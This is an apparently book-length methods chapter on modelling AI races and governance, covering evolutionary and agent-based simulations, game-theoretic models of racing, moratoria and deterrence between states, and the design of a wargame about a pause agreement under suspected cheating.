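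The copying threshold is still useful with three developers. It is the risk above which a developer should choose safety if it has no idea what its rivals will do and thinks it equally likely that zero, one or two of them will choose safety. But a race to AGI may happen only once, which would leave no earlier winners to copy. Copying is more plausible for things developers do repeatedly, such as testing and releasing models. Even then, developers may act before anyone can know what is profitable, as OpenAI did when it promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

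Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the race on 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company racing against one other company. Unsafe moves were faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of that loss rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

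The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was less consistent. Reacting to a rival's last move looks like adaptation, but a player who takes a risk to catch up may well be thinking about the end of the race.

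Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the broad pattern with a copying model, but it fitted best at $\beta = 0.01$. At that value, an advantage of 100 units, equal to the whole prize, gives only a 73 percent chance of copying. The participants each had one rival and no population of earlier players to copy, so the fit is weak evidence that people decide by copying. It is also unclear how the results would change with more players. When Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game in groups of three to five, the effect of adding competitors varied.

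### Users, developers and regulators

Researchers have since used evolutionary models to study how governments might influence the race. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) keep the same copying rule. Later models add users, and copying is a more natural assumption for them because there are so many.

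*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) simulates populations of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers whether to follow the rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement costs them money, so regulators who skip it always earn more, and the practice spreads. Heavier fines on developers don't help, because no regulator imposes them.

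Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In the first, governments pay regulators for catching unsafe developers. As more developers comply, regulators have fewer violations to catch and the incentive weakens, so it can sustain some safe development but not complete compliance. In the second, users refuse AI systems whose regulator has a bad record, which costs that regulator its funding. This incentive remains even when every developer follows the rules, as long as the funding a regulator would lose exceeds the cost of enforcement.

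The second remedy is demanding because users must know the regulators' records and act on them. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users in more detail, with five strategies that differ in when people adopt an AI system and how often they check its outputs. Treating regulators as a large population is harder to defend. There might be enough private audit firms for them to copy one another, but most countries have only a few public bodies that could regulate AI, and those can usually foresee a new reward or penalty.

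### When agent-based models help AI governance

Agent-based models are most useful for questions about users, employees, customers and small firms. Members of these groups differ from one another and influence mainly those they know. Governments often need to know how quickly something will spread as well as where it will end, and an equilibrium gives only the end point. A wargame could include one player who speaks for "the public", but that player would have to guess the result that an agent-based model computes from individual choices.

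Models of the race between developers could also benefit from this kind of detail. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that existing race models concentrate on winner-takes-all competition and neglect the society around it. For example, users' trust might speed up or slow a risky race, and a public scandal might change what developers gain from cutting corners.

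Agent-based models also suit planning under deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. The planner tests each policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions and looks for one that does tolerably well in most of them, rather than the best one for a single forecast. The planner then examines the combinations in which that policy fails. A computer can run a simple agent-based model thousands of times overnight, but nobody could hold that many wargames.

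A government might have to choose between removing copies of the hacking tool from websites and paying for faster security repairs. Suppose that removals would leave 1,000 victims if the tool spreads slowly and 50,000 if it spreads fast, while repairs would leave 3,000 and 8,000. Removals then leave fewer victims on average only if the chance of fast spread is below about 5 percent, so the government only needs to judge whether the chance is likely to be that small.

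A large number of runs can give a false sense of precision, however. If repairs do better in 80 percent of runs, that figure depends on which assumptions the researcher included and how often, so it isn't the probability that repairs would do better in reality. And if every run contains the same mistaken rule, more runs won't reveal it.

For a strategic question such as whether a pause will hold, a researcher could put the simulated public inside a game, so that governments choose strategically and the public reacts. Some advocates of agent-based models would simulate governments and leading developers as agents too, but that would be a mistake for this kind of question.

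### Calibrating and checking the model

The researcher should first check that the program does what its author intended, ideally on a case with a known answer. In the evolutionary models above, payoffs have no influence when $\beta = 0$, so a strategy that starts with one actor in a population of 100 should take over in about 1% of runs, as long as no actor experiments at random. If it takes over in 5% over many runs, the code has an error.

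Calibration means choosing the model's numbers to match evidence. For the hacking tool, the researcher could take each person's number of acquaintances from surveys and adjust the rate of adoption until the model reproduces the first month of downloads. The researcher should then test whether the model predicts the second month of downloads, which must not have been used for calibration. The model should also reproduce other patterns, such as which forums adopt the tool first, because different rules can produce the same total number of downloads.

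The AI race models have hardly begun this process. Han and colleagues built theirs partly because data on the race were hard to get, and their prize of 10,000 and safety cost of 1 are illustrative. Fernández Domingos and Han compare a model with behaviour, but the test is weak because the model has two adjustable parameters and only three levels of risk to match.

Even a model that passes these tests may fail when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that people who anticipate a new policy may drop the habits that researchers measured under the old one. A model calibrated in a year without fines could reproduce that year perfectly and still miss the rush before the fines begin. The best safeguard is to test the model on an earlier policy change, if there was one.

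### The three methods compared

An evolutionary game model has payoffs, like a game-theoretic model, and agents with limited foresight, like an agent-based model, so it has no separate column here.

| | Wargame | Game-theoretic model | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | People who play the actors | Idealised players who choose their best response | Simulated actors who follow set rules |
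| Number of actors | Usually two to about a dozen | Usually two to five | Hundreds to millions |
| Foresight | As much as the players can manage | Each player allows for what the others will choose | Usually little or none |
| Runs | Often one, rarely more than a few dozen | None, though the researcher can solve it again with other assumptions | Hundreds or thousands |
| Output | An account of what the players did and why | The conditions under which a set of choices is stable | The range of patterns that the rules produce |
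| Main weakness | Another group of players might act differently | The payoffs may be wrong, and real actors may not reason this way | Different rules can produce the same pattern |

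## Building and solving a game-theoretic model

A researcher builds a game-theoretic model by choosing its players, moves, timing, information and payoffs, and then solves it for equilibria. The researcher then changes each assumption in turn and solves the model again, because the result often depends on an assumption that looked harmless.

RAND's model of the race to AGI is small enough to solve by hand. The table lists its assumptions and a plausible alternative to each.

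| | RAND's model | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two identical countries | Firms, or more than two countries |
| Moves | Accelerate or restrain | Also sabotage the rival |
| Timing | Both choose once, at the same moment | One country goes first, or both choose again every year |
| Information | Both know every number and agree on it | Each knows only its own progress |
| Payoffs | The value of being first or second, minus a fixed cost if anyone accelerates | A cost that grows if both accelerate |

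### From assumptions to payoffs

Abraham and colleagues describe the race with four quantities. The country that develops AGI first receives $A$, and the other receives $B$. If both countries accelerate or both restrain, each has an even chance of being first. If only one restrains, it comes first with probability $x$, less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose $c$ to account for the harm that a riskier AGI might do.

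The RAND study leaves these quantities as letters, so suppose that $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.3$. If both countries restrain, each can expect $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 20 = 60$. A country that accelerates alone can expect $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 20 = 76$, less the cost, and its rival can expect 44, less the cost. If both accelerate, each can expect 60, less the cost. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore adds this much to a country's expected prize:

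$$g = (0.5 - x)(A - B) = 0.2 \times 80 = 16$$

With $c = 10$, the payoffs are as follows. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| $c = 10$ | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

We can solve the game by finding Country 1's best response to each of Country 2's moves. If Country 2 restrains, Country 1 gets 60 by restraining and 66 by accelerating. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 34 by restraining and 50 by accelerating. Country 1 therefore accelerates in both cases, and so does Country 2, because the game is symmetric. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both countries get 50 but would each get 60 if both restrained.

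Now double the cost.

| $c = 20$ | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 60, 60 | 24, 56 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 56, 24 | 40, 40 |

Restraint is now the best response to restraint (60 against 56), but acceleration is still the best response to acceleration (40 against 24). This is a coordination game with two equilibria, and what each country does depends on what it expects. If Country 1 thinks its rival will restrain with probability $q$, restraint is worth $60q + 24(1-q)$ and acceleration $56q + 40(1-q)$. Restraint pays only if $q$ is at least 0.8. The general condition is

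$$q \ge \frac{g}{c}$$

So a government that is 75 percent sure its rival will hold back should still accelerate, even though both know that mutual restraint is best for both. If the cost were 40 instead of 20, 40 percent confidence would be enough to justify holding back.

### The assumption that decides the game

In RAND's model, the cost $c$ is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once Country 2 accelerates, $c$ doesn't affect Country 1's choice. Mutual acceleration would therefore still be an equilibrium however large $c$ was.

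Suppose instead that the cost stays at 20 if one country accelerates but rises to 40 if both do, and the prize is unchanged. The payoff from mutual acceleration falls from 40 to 20, while a country that restrains while its rival accelerates still gets 24. Restraint is now each country's best choice whatever the other does, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

Each country weighs $g$ against the loss from one racer if its rival restrains, and against the extra loss from a second racer if its rival accelerates. The possible results of these two comparisons give four possible games.

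| | A second racer adds less than $g$ | A second racer adds more than $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| One racer costs less than $g$ | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| One racer costs more than $g$ | Coordination game | Restraint is always best |

In a game of chicken, each country accelerates if it expects its rival to give way, and gives way if it expects its rival to accelerate. Costs of 10 when one country races and 30 when both do would produce this game. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. Within their model they are right, since chicken would require accelerated development to make the world safer. But their assumption of a fixed cost excludes the whole right-hand column before any values are chosen. Whether that column matters depends partly on engineering. If the main danger is one badly controlled system, the first racer may bring most of it, but the second may add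 a great deal if the danger comes from two hastily built systems facing each other in a military crisis.

The same cancellation produces a much bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where players deploy AGI early "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". Waiting doesn't lower the risk in that model, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether players wait. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a different payoff, a country's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This payoff has no term for a disaster, so the severity of a disaster can't affect the outcome.

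Timing can matter as much as cost. Suppose Country 1 moves first, in public, and can't reverse its choice. The researcher solves this version backwards, starting with Country 2's response. In the coordination game ($c = 20$), Country 2 will copy Country 1, so Country 1 gets 60 if it restrains and 40 if it accelerates. It therefore restrains, and Country 2 does the same. In the prisoner's dilemma ($c = 10$), Country 2 will accelerate whatever Country 1 does, so Country 1 accelerates too, and moving first doesn't help.

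The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose Country 1 puts the cost at 10, Country 2 puts it at 20, and each knows the other's view. Country 1 will accelerate whatever Country 2 does. Country 2 would prefer mutual restraint, but it expects Country 1 to accelerate, so it accelerates too. Convincing only one government of the danger therefore does not prevent a race.

### Playing the game repeatedly

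Countries can change course before AGI arrives, so in the repeated version of RAND's model, both choose whether to restrain or race in every round. With probability $p$, AGI has not arrived by the end of the round and they play again. Otherwise, the game ends and they receive the payoffs already described. Each round without AGI gives the countries a return from ordinary AI progress: $C$ to each if both restrain, $D$ to each if both race, $E$ to a country that restrains alone and $F$ to one that races alone.

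The countries must not know which round will be the last. If they did, neither would have a reason to show restraint in that round. Restraint in the round before would then earn no reward, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, so the agreement would fail from the start.

An agreement can work if each country threatens to race forever once the other has raced, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Take the prisoner's dilemma with $c = 10$, and let $C = 3$, $D = 2$, $E = 1$ and $F = 6$. At $p = 0.8$, the countries can expect $0.8/0.2 = 4$ rounds of interim returns. Lasting cooperation is worth $60 + 4 \times 3 = 72$ to each, and a permanent race is worth $50 + 4 \times 2 = 58$. A country that breaks the agreement has a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives while it is racing alone. Otherwise it collects 6 and then faces the permanent race:

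$$0.2 \times 66 + 0.8 \times (6 + 58) = 64.4$$

Since 72 is more than 64.4, both countries keep the agreement. At $p = 0.3$, cooperation is worth 61.3 and cheating is worth 63.3, so the agreement fails. The threshold is about $p = 0.44$. $E$ doesn't affect this comparison, but the threat to keep racing is credible only if $E$ is low enough. At $p = 0.8$, $E$ has to be below 6; otherwise, a country would rather restrain alone than join a permanent race.

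This kind of agreement is strongest when AGI seems far away, which is also when it is least needed. Abraham and colleagues hold $p$ constant, an assumption they suggest relaxing. If both governments knew the date after which $p$ would stay below the tipping point, the agreement could unravel backwards from that date, as it does from a known last round.

A "round" is the time it takes to notice a rival's move and respond. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AGI arrives in any given year. With yearly rounds, $p$ is 0.4, and cheating narrowly beats cooperation (62.5 against 62). If faster monitoring let the countries respond every six months, $p$ would be 0.63. Even with the same preferences and the interim returns halved to match the shorter round, cooperation would then beat cheating by 62.6 to 58.9, so the agreement would hold.

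All of this assumes perfect detection. Each country learns after every round exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a cheat with probability $d$ per round, and that the cheat keeps racing alone until they do. At $p = 0.8$, the value $V$ of cheating satisfies

$$V = 0.2 \times 66 + 0.8 \times \big(6 + 58d + (1-d)V\big)$$

This is below 72 as long as $d$ is above 32 percent, so fairly poor inspectors would be good enough. But if honest behaviour looks like cheating in one round out of ten, the value of the agreement falls from 72 to 68, because a grim trigger never returns to cooperation after an alarm. A milder punishment would lose less to false alarms but would also deter real cheating less.

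*IAEA Solution* (2022) models a technology leader that shares some of its advances with a laggard in return for restraint on the most dangerous work. In the model, this bargain can hold even when neither side can verify the other's compliance, though sometimes only if the technology gap between them is moderate.

### When a head start lasts

RAND's repeated game also makes agreements easier to sustain because a country's chance of being first depends only on the moves in the current round, so a year of secret racing leaves no lasting lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, by contrast, capability accumulates. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Safety research advances at a speed $v$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a firm that paces itself develops at speed $v$ too.

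In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate $\lambda$ whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by $(1-v)(\alpha-\beta)$, but they run the risk $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below this first cutoff, both firms prefer racing, and no agreement to pace can last. The second cutoff is $(1-v)\alpha$, the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival doesn't. When $\lambda$ is above this cutoff, a leading firm gains by slowing at least briefly, even if its rival never does. When $\lambda$ is between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria.

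With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research ran at 0.9 of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because firms that pace give up less growth.

How soon a rival must discover a hidden sprint depends on the risk. With $v = 0.5$ again and a discount rate of 3, the firms can sustain pacing at a risk of 0.9 if the rival discovers a hidden sprint within 0.61 units of time. At a risk of 0.7, the limit is 0.20. The unit has no calendar meaning, but the comparison suggests that firms that think the danger is moderate need to discover a sprint much sooner than firms that think it is severe.

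Two assumptions here are questionable. The first is that a hidden AI model creates no risk until the firm deploys it, but a system can also do damage inside a laboratory. The second is that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so slowing down can't free researchers to work on it.

### What rivals know about each other

Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it lets a firm respond quickly when a rival cheats. In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), transparency can do harm. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and $1 - e$ if a rival's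 AI works, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by $\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in $n$ when there are $n$ teams. The gain and the added risk balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, or at full safety if that value is more than 1.

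If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the team just behind it. A laggard that trails by $\Delta$ can win only by setting its safety below $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's safety level. It gains nothing by doing so if $(1-e)s$ is at least $s - \Delta$. The leader therefore chooses $s = \Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity ($e = 1$) and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster.

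The table gives the overall risk of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Making every team's capability public raises the risk further between bitter enemies but lowers it in the friendlier example. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too strong, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the top-left cell rises from 0 to 60 percent.

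In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The chance that country $i$ beats country $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(k_i - k_j)}}$$

where $k$ is capability minus safety, $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is, and $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant. A lead of 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time at $m = 1$ and 99 percent at $m = 10$. In their main example, public information is riskier than private information only above about $m = 6$. When luck matters more than that, two evenly matched countries gain little by cutting corners, and countries that discover they are far apart compete less.

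Two models are relevant to proposals, such as OpenAI's, that developers publish their rate of progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model has no repeated play, so disclosure can't deter cheating and can only show rivals how close they are to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know they start level, so disclosure matters for catching cheats. A real disclosure rule would have both effects, but neither model shows their combined result.

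Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical cases. Estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily. This fits the idea that countries take more risks once effort reliably brings success, but the United States had also entered the war by then. Their other cases, including the race to launch a satellite and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, also have more than one possible explanation, so they show how the mechanism might work in practice but don't test it.

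In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions also affect the risk. This seems to contradict the RAND variant in which a second racer adds danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues divide a fixed amount of responsibility between two countries, so each one's precautions protect it less and each is tempted to rely on the other. In the RAND variant, the second racer adds to the total. Assuming that both countries affect the risk can therefore make the modelled race safer or more dangerous, depending on how the modeller formalises the assumption.

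In models where a race unfolds over time, a laggard can catch up. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), knowledge grows partly by chance, and a laggard may overtake the leader before either deploys anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model in which a wider gap between competitors raises the risk if they are bitter enemies but lowers it if their rivalry is milder.

### What would make a moratorium stable

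In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. This assumption is hard to accept if the disaster might be human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets no such limit on how bad a disaster can be. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work) or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system. The harm from losing control is measured in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

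For two equally capable states, the table shows how large that cost must be before pausing is the best response. The values follow from the paper's formulas.

| | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7 instead of 1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice as much luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states are in a coordination game. Doubling the role of luck cuts the higher threshold by three quarters, more than the smaller prize does. So people who disagree about whether a moratorium is realistic may partly be disagreeing about whether a sprint would work.

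When two states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races, which cannot happen in RAND's symmetric model. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both move at the same pace, this outcome occurs as long as the harm from losing control is below about 3.9. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent.

In this model, a state can gain by pausing while its rival races, because only the winner's safety counts and there is no disaster if the pausing state wins. As in RAND's model, someone always builds the technology. When both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, but without any danger. The model therefore assumes a very favourable kind of moratorium, a delay that completely solves the safety problem. A pause that ended with the problem half solved, or a permanent ban, would need different payoffs.

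Roussel and colleagues also argue that the conditions for a moratorium are closer to being met, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. These are signs of concern, but we can't infer from them whether any government puts the cost above 1.6 safe victories. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. These are reasons to look closely at the paper's assumptions, though not objections to its algebra.

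### Sabotage and deterrence

In the model so far, a country can respond to a racing rival only by racing too. In practice, it might instead attack the rival's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which a state refrains from rushing to build superintelligence because its rivals would disable the project.

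*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

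Repetition helps in Abraham and colleagues' model but hurts in Root's, although both are RAND papers about two countries that start in a prisoner's dilemma. A likely reason is that a threat of future punishment works only if the victim can still carry it out. A successful first strike, or a weapon that settles the contest, removes that ability.

A threat of sabotage also has to be credible, and backward reasoning can test whether it is. Suppose the United States is racing. China can accept this or sabotage American data centres, and the United States can then back down or escalate to war. Let the loss to China be 10 if it attacks and Washington backs down, 200 if there is a war and 60 if it does nothing and the United States wins. If China thinks Washington will back down with probability $b$, it attacks when

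$$10b + 200(1-b) < 60$$

This requires $b$ to be above 74 percent. If China counted an American victory as a loss of 100, for example because it expected to lose its sovereignty, 53 percent would be enough.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into similar steps and estimates a probability for each. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone, a 60 percent chance that China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. If China also put the chance of the United States backing down at 60 percent, then in the example it would attack if defeat meant a loss of 100 but not if it meant a loss of 60.

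The steps are closely linked in the game, but the multiplication treats them as largely independent. Delaney himself notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects escalation. He adds that the United States might not race openly if it expected to be attacked and then to back down. In that case deterrence would have worked without any sabotage, so the chance of an attack is a poor measure of how much the threat matters.

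Much of the remaining dispute is about information. A missile launch is a clear event, whereas a country can enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never cross an obvious line. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, as NATO's does when Russian aircraft approach its borders. He also suggests that anyone who wants the strategy to succeed should favour remote data centres and less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see the work and sabotage it with few deaths. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

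### What invented payoffs can show

Critics usually complain that the researcher invents the payoffs in all these models and can therefore get any answer. This is a fair criticism of a single solved example. Raising $c$ from 10 to 20 changed the race from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game, and nobody has measured $c$.

The complaint has less force against a threshold. In RAND's model, the game changes when $c$ exceeds $g$, whatever their values, so a reader who rejects the number 10 can use another. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes nothing, because only comparisons between payoffs matter.

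Thresholds are also useful when the inputs are known only as ranges. Suppose advisers agree only that the advantage of being first, $A - B$, is between 40 and 120, and that $x$ is between 0.2 and 0.45. Then $g$ is between 2 and 36. If they think $c$ is 50, every combination gives a coordination game, and they can concentrate on building confidence that the other side is complying. They still don't know how much confidence they need, since $g/c$ could be from 4 to 72 percent.

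A threshold can also show which disagreement is worth settling. Two officials who put $c$ at 10 and 20 are in different games when $x = 0.3$. If they learn that cutting safety work barely helps, so that a lone restrainer still wins 45 percent of the time, $g$ falls to 4 and both are in a coordination game, even though they still disagree about the danger. Evidence on $x$ is probably easier to get than evidence on $c$, because developers know roughly how much time their safety testing takes.

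None of this protects against a mistake in the model's structure. If a second racer adds danger of its own, for example, the condition $c > g$ does not determine whether mutual acceleration is stable. The researcher should therefore compare models with different structures as well as different numbers. Greater harm from a disaster favours restraint in the models by Abraham, Roussel and their colleagues, but makes no difference in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where waiting doesn't reduce the danger. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share a source. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise Armstrong and colleagues' model, and Roussel and colleagues build on it, so the winner's safety level determines the risk in the basic version of all three models.

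## Designing and running a wargame

A wargame doesn't require numerical payoffs, because the players decide what is worth risking. The designer still makes as many assumptions as a modeller does, but they are harder to spot because they are in the briefings, the rules and the umpire's rulings instead of in a formula.

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) examines how professional military games fail. It starts from the elements Peter Perla listed in *The Art of Wargaming*: objectives, scenario, data, models, rules, players and analysis. A mistake in any of them can spoil the result. This section's worked example is the pause agreement between two governments and three developers, at the point when one government suspects cheating.

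### A question that a game can answer

A wargame is a poor way to find out whether a pause on AI training will hold. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". A game can point to possibilities and potential links between cause and effect, but people must judge whether those links hold outside the game.

A better question is whether a right to demand inspections makes the signatories more likely to keep the pause over the next nine months once one of them suspects another of breaking it. The researcher should also define failure before the first run. In this game, the pause fails if any developer starts training a more capable model or either government withdraws.

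Sponsors often have unstated aims, such as winning support for a policy, and Weuve and colleagues advise designers to uncover them. A group that campaigns for inspections may want a game in which inspections work. Other sponsors want a discussion rather than a game, which wargamers call a BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting Around a Table". Rubel distinguishes a wargame from a discussion by whether the record contains anything besides what people said. He wouldn't call an event a wargame if nobody made a decision and faced its result, which would exclude some tabletop exercises.

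### Who gets a seat

The removal test gives a first list of seats. In the pause game, the government of North hosts two developers, Alder and Birch, and the government of South hosts a third, Cedar.

The names are invented so that players respond to the strategic problem rather than act as they imagine a particular country would. SIGNAL, an online and board game about nuclear escalation between three fictional countries, uses invented names for the same reason (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*). The drawback is that specialists on China or the United States can't use most of what they know, so a game meant to explore American policy should use the real names.

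Some actors are important but dull to play. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* reviews The Endgame, a game about the AI industry for about 40 players. An early version included the European Union, but its players found little to do, so the designer kept only the United States and China. The reviewer, also a game designer, objects that including only two states perhaps presupposes a conflict between them. An umpire can play an important actor that rarely moves. In the pause game, the umpire plays investors, the press and other states from a one-page sheet, so that each behaves the same way in every run.

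Two people share each seat, so they have to talk before they decide, and a note-taker can hear their reasons. On each government team, one player is responsible for security and the other for the economy, because real governments also bargain internally.

### Recruiting players

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that behaviour in wargames is closer to real decision-making than behaviour in other methods, partly because elite players are more like actual decision-makers than the usual survey respondents are. However, Reddie (2024) lists elite versus non-elite play among the field's open questions.

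Few officials are available to play, and an experiment needs many runs. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that most SIGNAL sessions recorded for research used paid participants. The game attracted thousands of players, but people often waited several minutes for two others to come online, and staff sometimes joined to fill the empty places. Researchers who do the same should exclude those games from the analysis, since staff know the hypothesis.

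Players also need some understanding of their role. Weuve and colleagues think a former ambassador could play the American president in a game about reorganising NATO, but a junior naval officer would probably be a bad choice. People who play far above their experience tend to return to problems at the level they know, so an engineer playing North's head of government might spend the whole turn on Cedar's electricity bill.

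For the pause game, the researcher could use graduate students for most runs, then hold a few with former officials and developers' policy staff. If the officials rely on an argument or move that no student thought of, the students' results probably don't apply to officials.

What the players know about one another also matters. In one online play of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about advanced AI, one participant had played before and expected his opponents, who came from the same AI safety programme, to want a happy ending. He asked to play China so that he could outmanoeuvre them. China won, but the result reflects those players and is weak evidence about Chinese policy.

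### What each side knows

In an open game, everyone sees the same situation, which makes the game easy to run. A game about suspected cheating has to be closed, meaning that some information is hidden from players. The Cove, an Australian Army website, recommends an independent umpire for closed games to control what each player learns and settle disputes.

The pause game starts with these private briefings.

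| Team | What only this team knows | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Government of North | Power use at Cedar's main data centre is up 30 percent, and analysts think a secret training run is as likely as not | To keep the pause, unless South is gaining a lead |
| Government of South | Military computers share Cedar's site | To keep the pause and protect the military computers |
| Alder | It could start a training run within a week | To lead the market without taking the blame for ending the pause |
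| Birch | Some of its customers also use Cedar, and their use has grown sharply | To keep its customers' trust |
| Cedar | It is keeping the pause, and the extra power serves customers | To protect its business secrets |

Cedar is innocent at the start, so the pause can fail over a false suspicion. Birch has evidence that might calm North, but Birch has to think of offering it, and North has to believe it. The briefings shouldn't tell anyone how to act, because a line such as "if the suspicion grows, you will resume training" would decide the result in advance.

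Players should lack information only for reasons that exist in the real situation. Rubel accepts that players may misjudge an enemy's position because their scouts saw too little. But if a faulty display puts a unit in the wrong place, the decisions that follow are an artefact of the game. North's players can reasonably be uncertain about Cedar, but they should know whether the rules allow a private meeting.

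Designers also choose whether to give each team specific winning conditions. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* favors having some way to win because it makes play more satisfying. But winning conditions can discourage cooperation. In the Intelligence Rising session, one of the American players complained that a single party could win or everyone could lose, with no way to win together. The pause game gives each team aims but declares no winner.

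### Moves and turns

Players who invent their own moves can surprise the designer, but limiting them to a list of moves makes runs comparable. SIGNAL combines the two approaches by fixing the costs and effects of military and economic moves while letting players negotiate any treaty that doesn't break the rules.

Giving players complete freedom leaves the umpire with a lot to decide. In The Endgame, a team could declare that it was releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, and only the umpire's discretion limited how much it could do in a turn.

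Every turn in the pause game, each developer chooses whether to keep the pause, train in secret or train openly, and each government chooses whether to uphold the agreement or withdraw. Each team may also take one action that it describes in its own words, such as making an accusation, sharing evidence or threatening sanctions.

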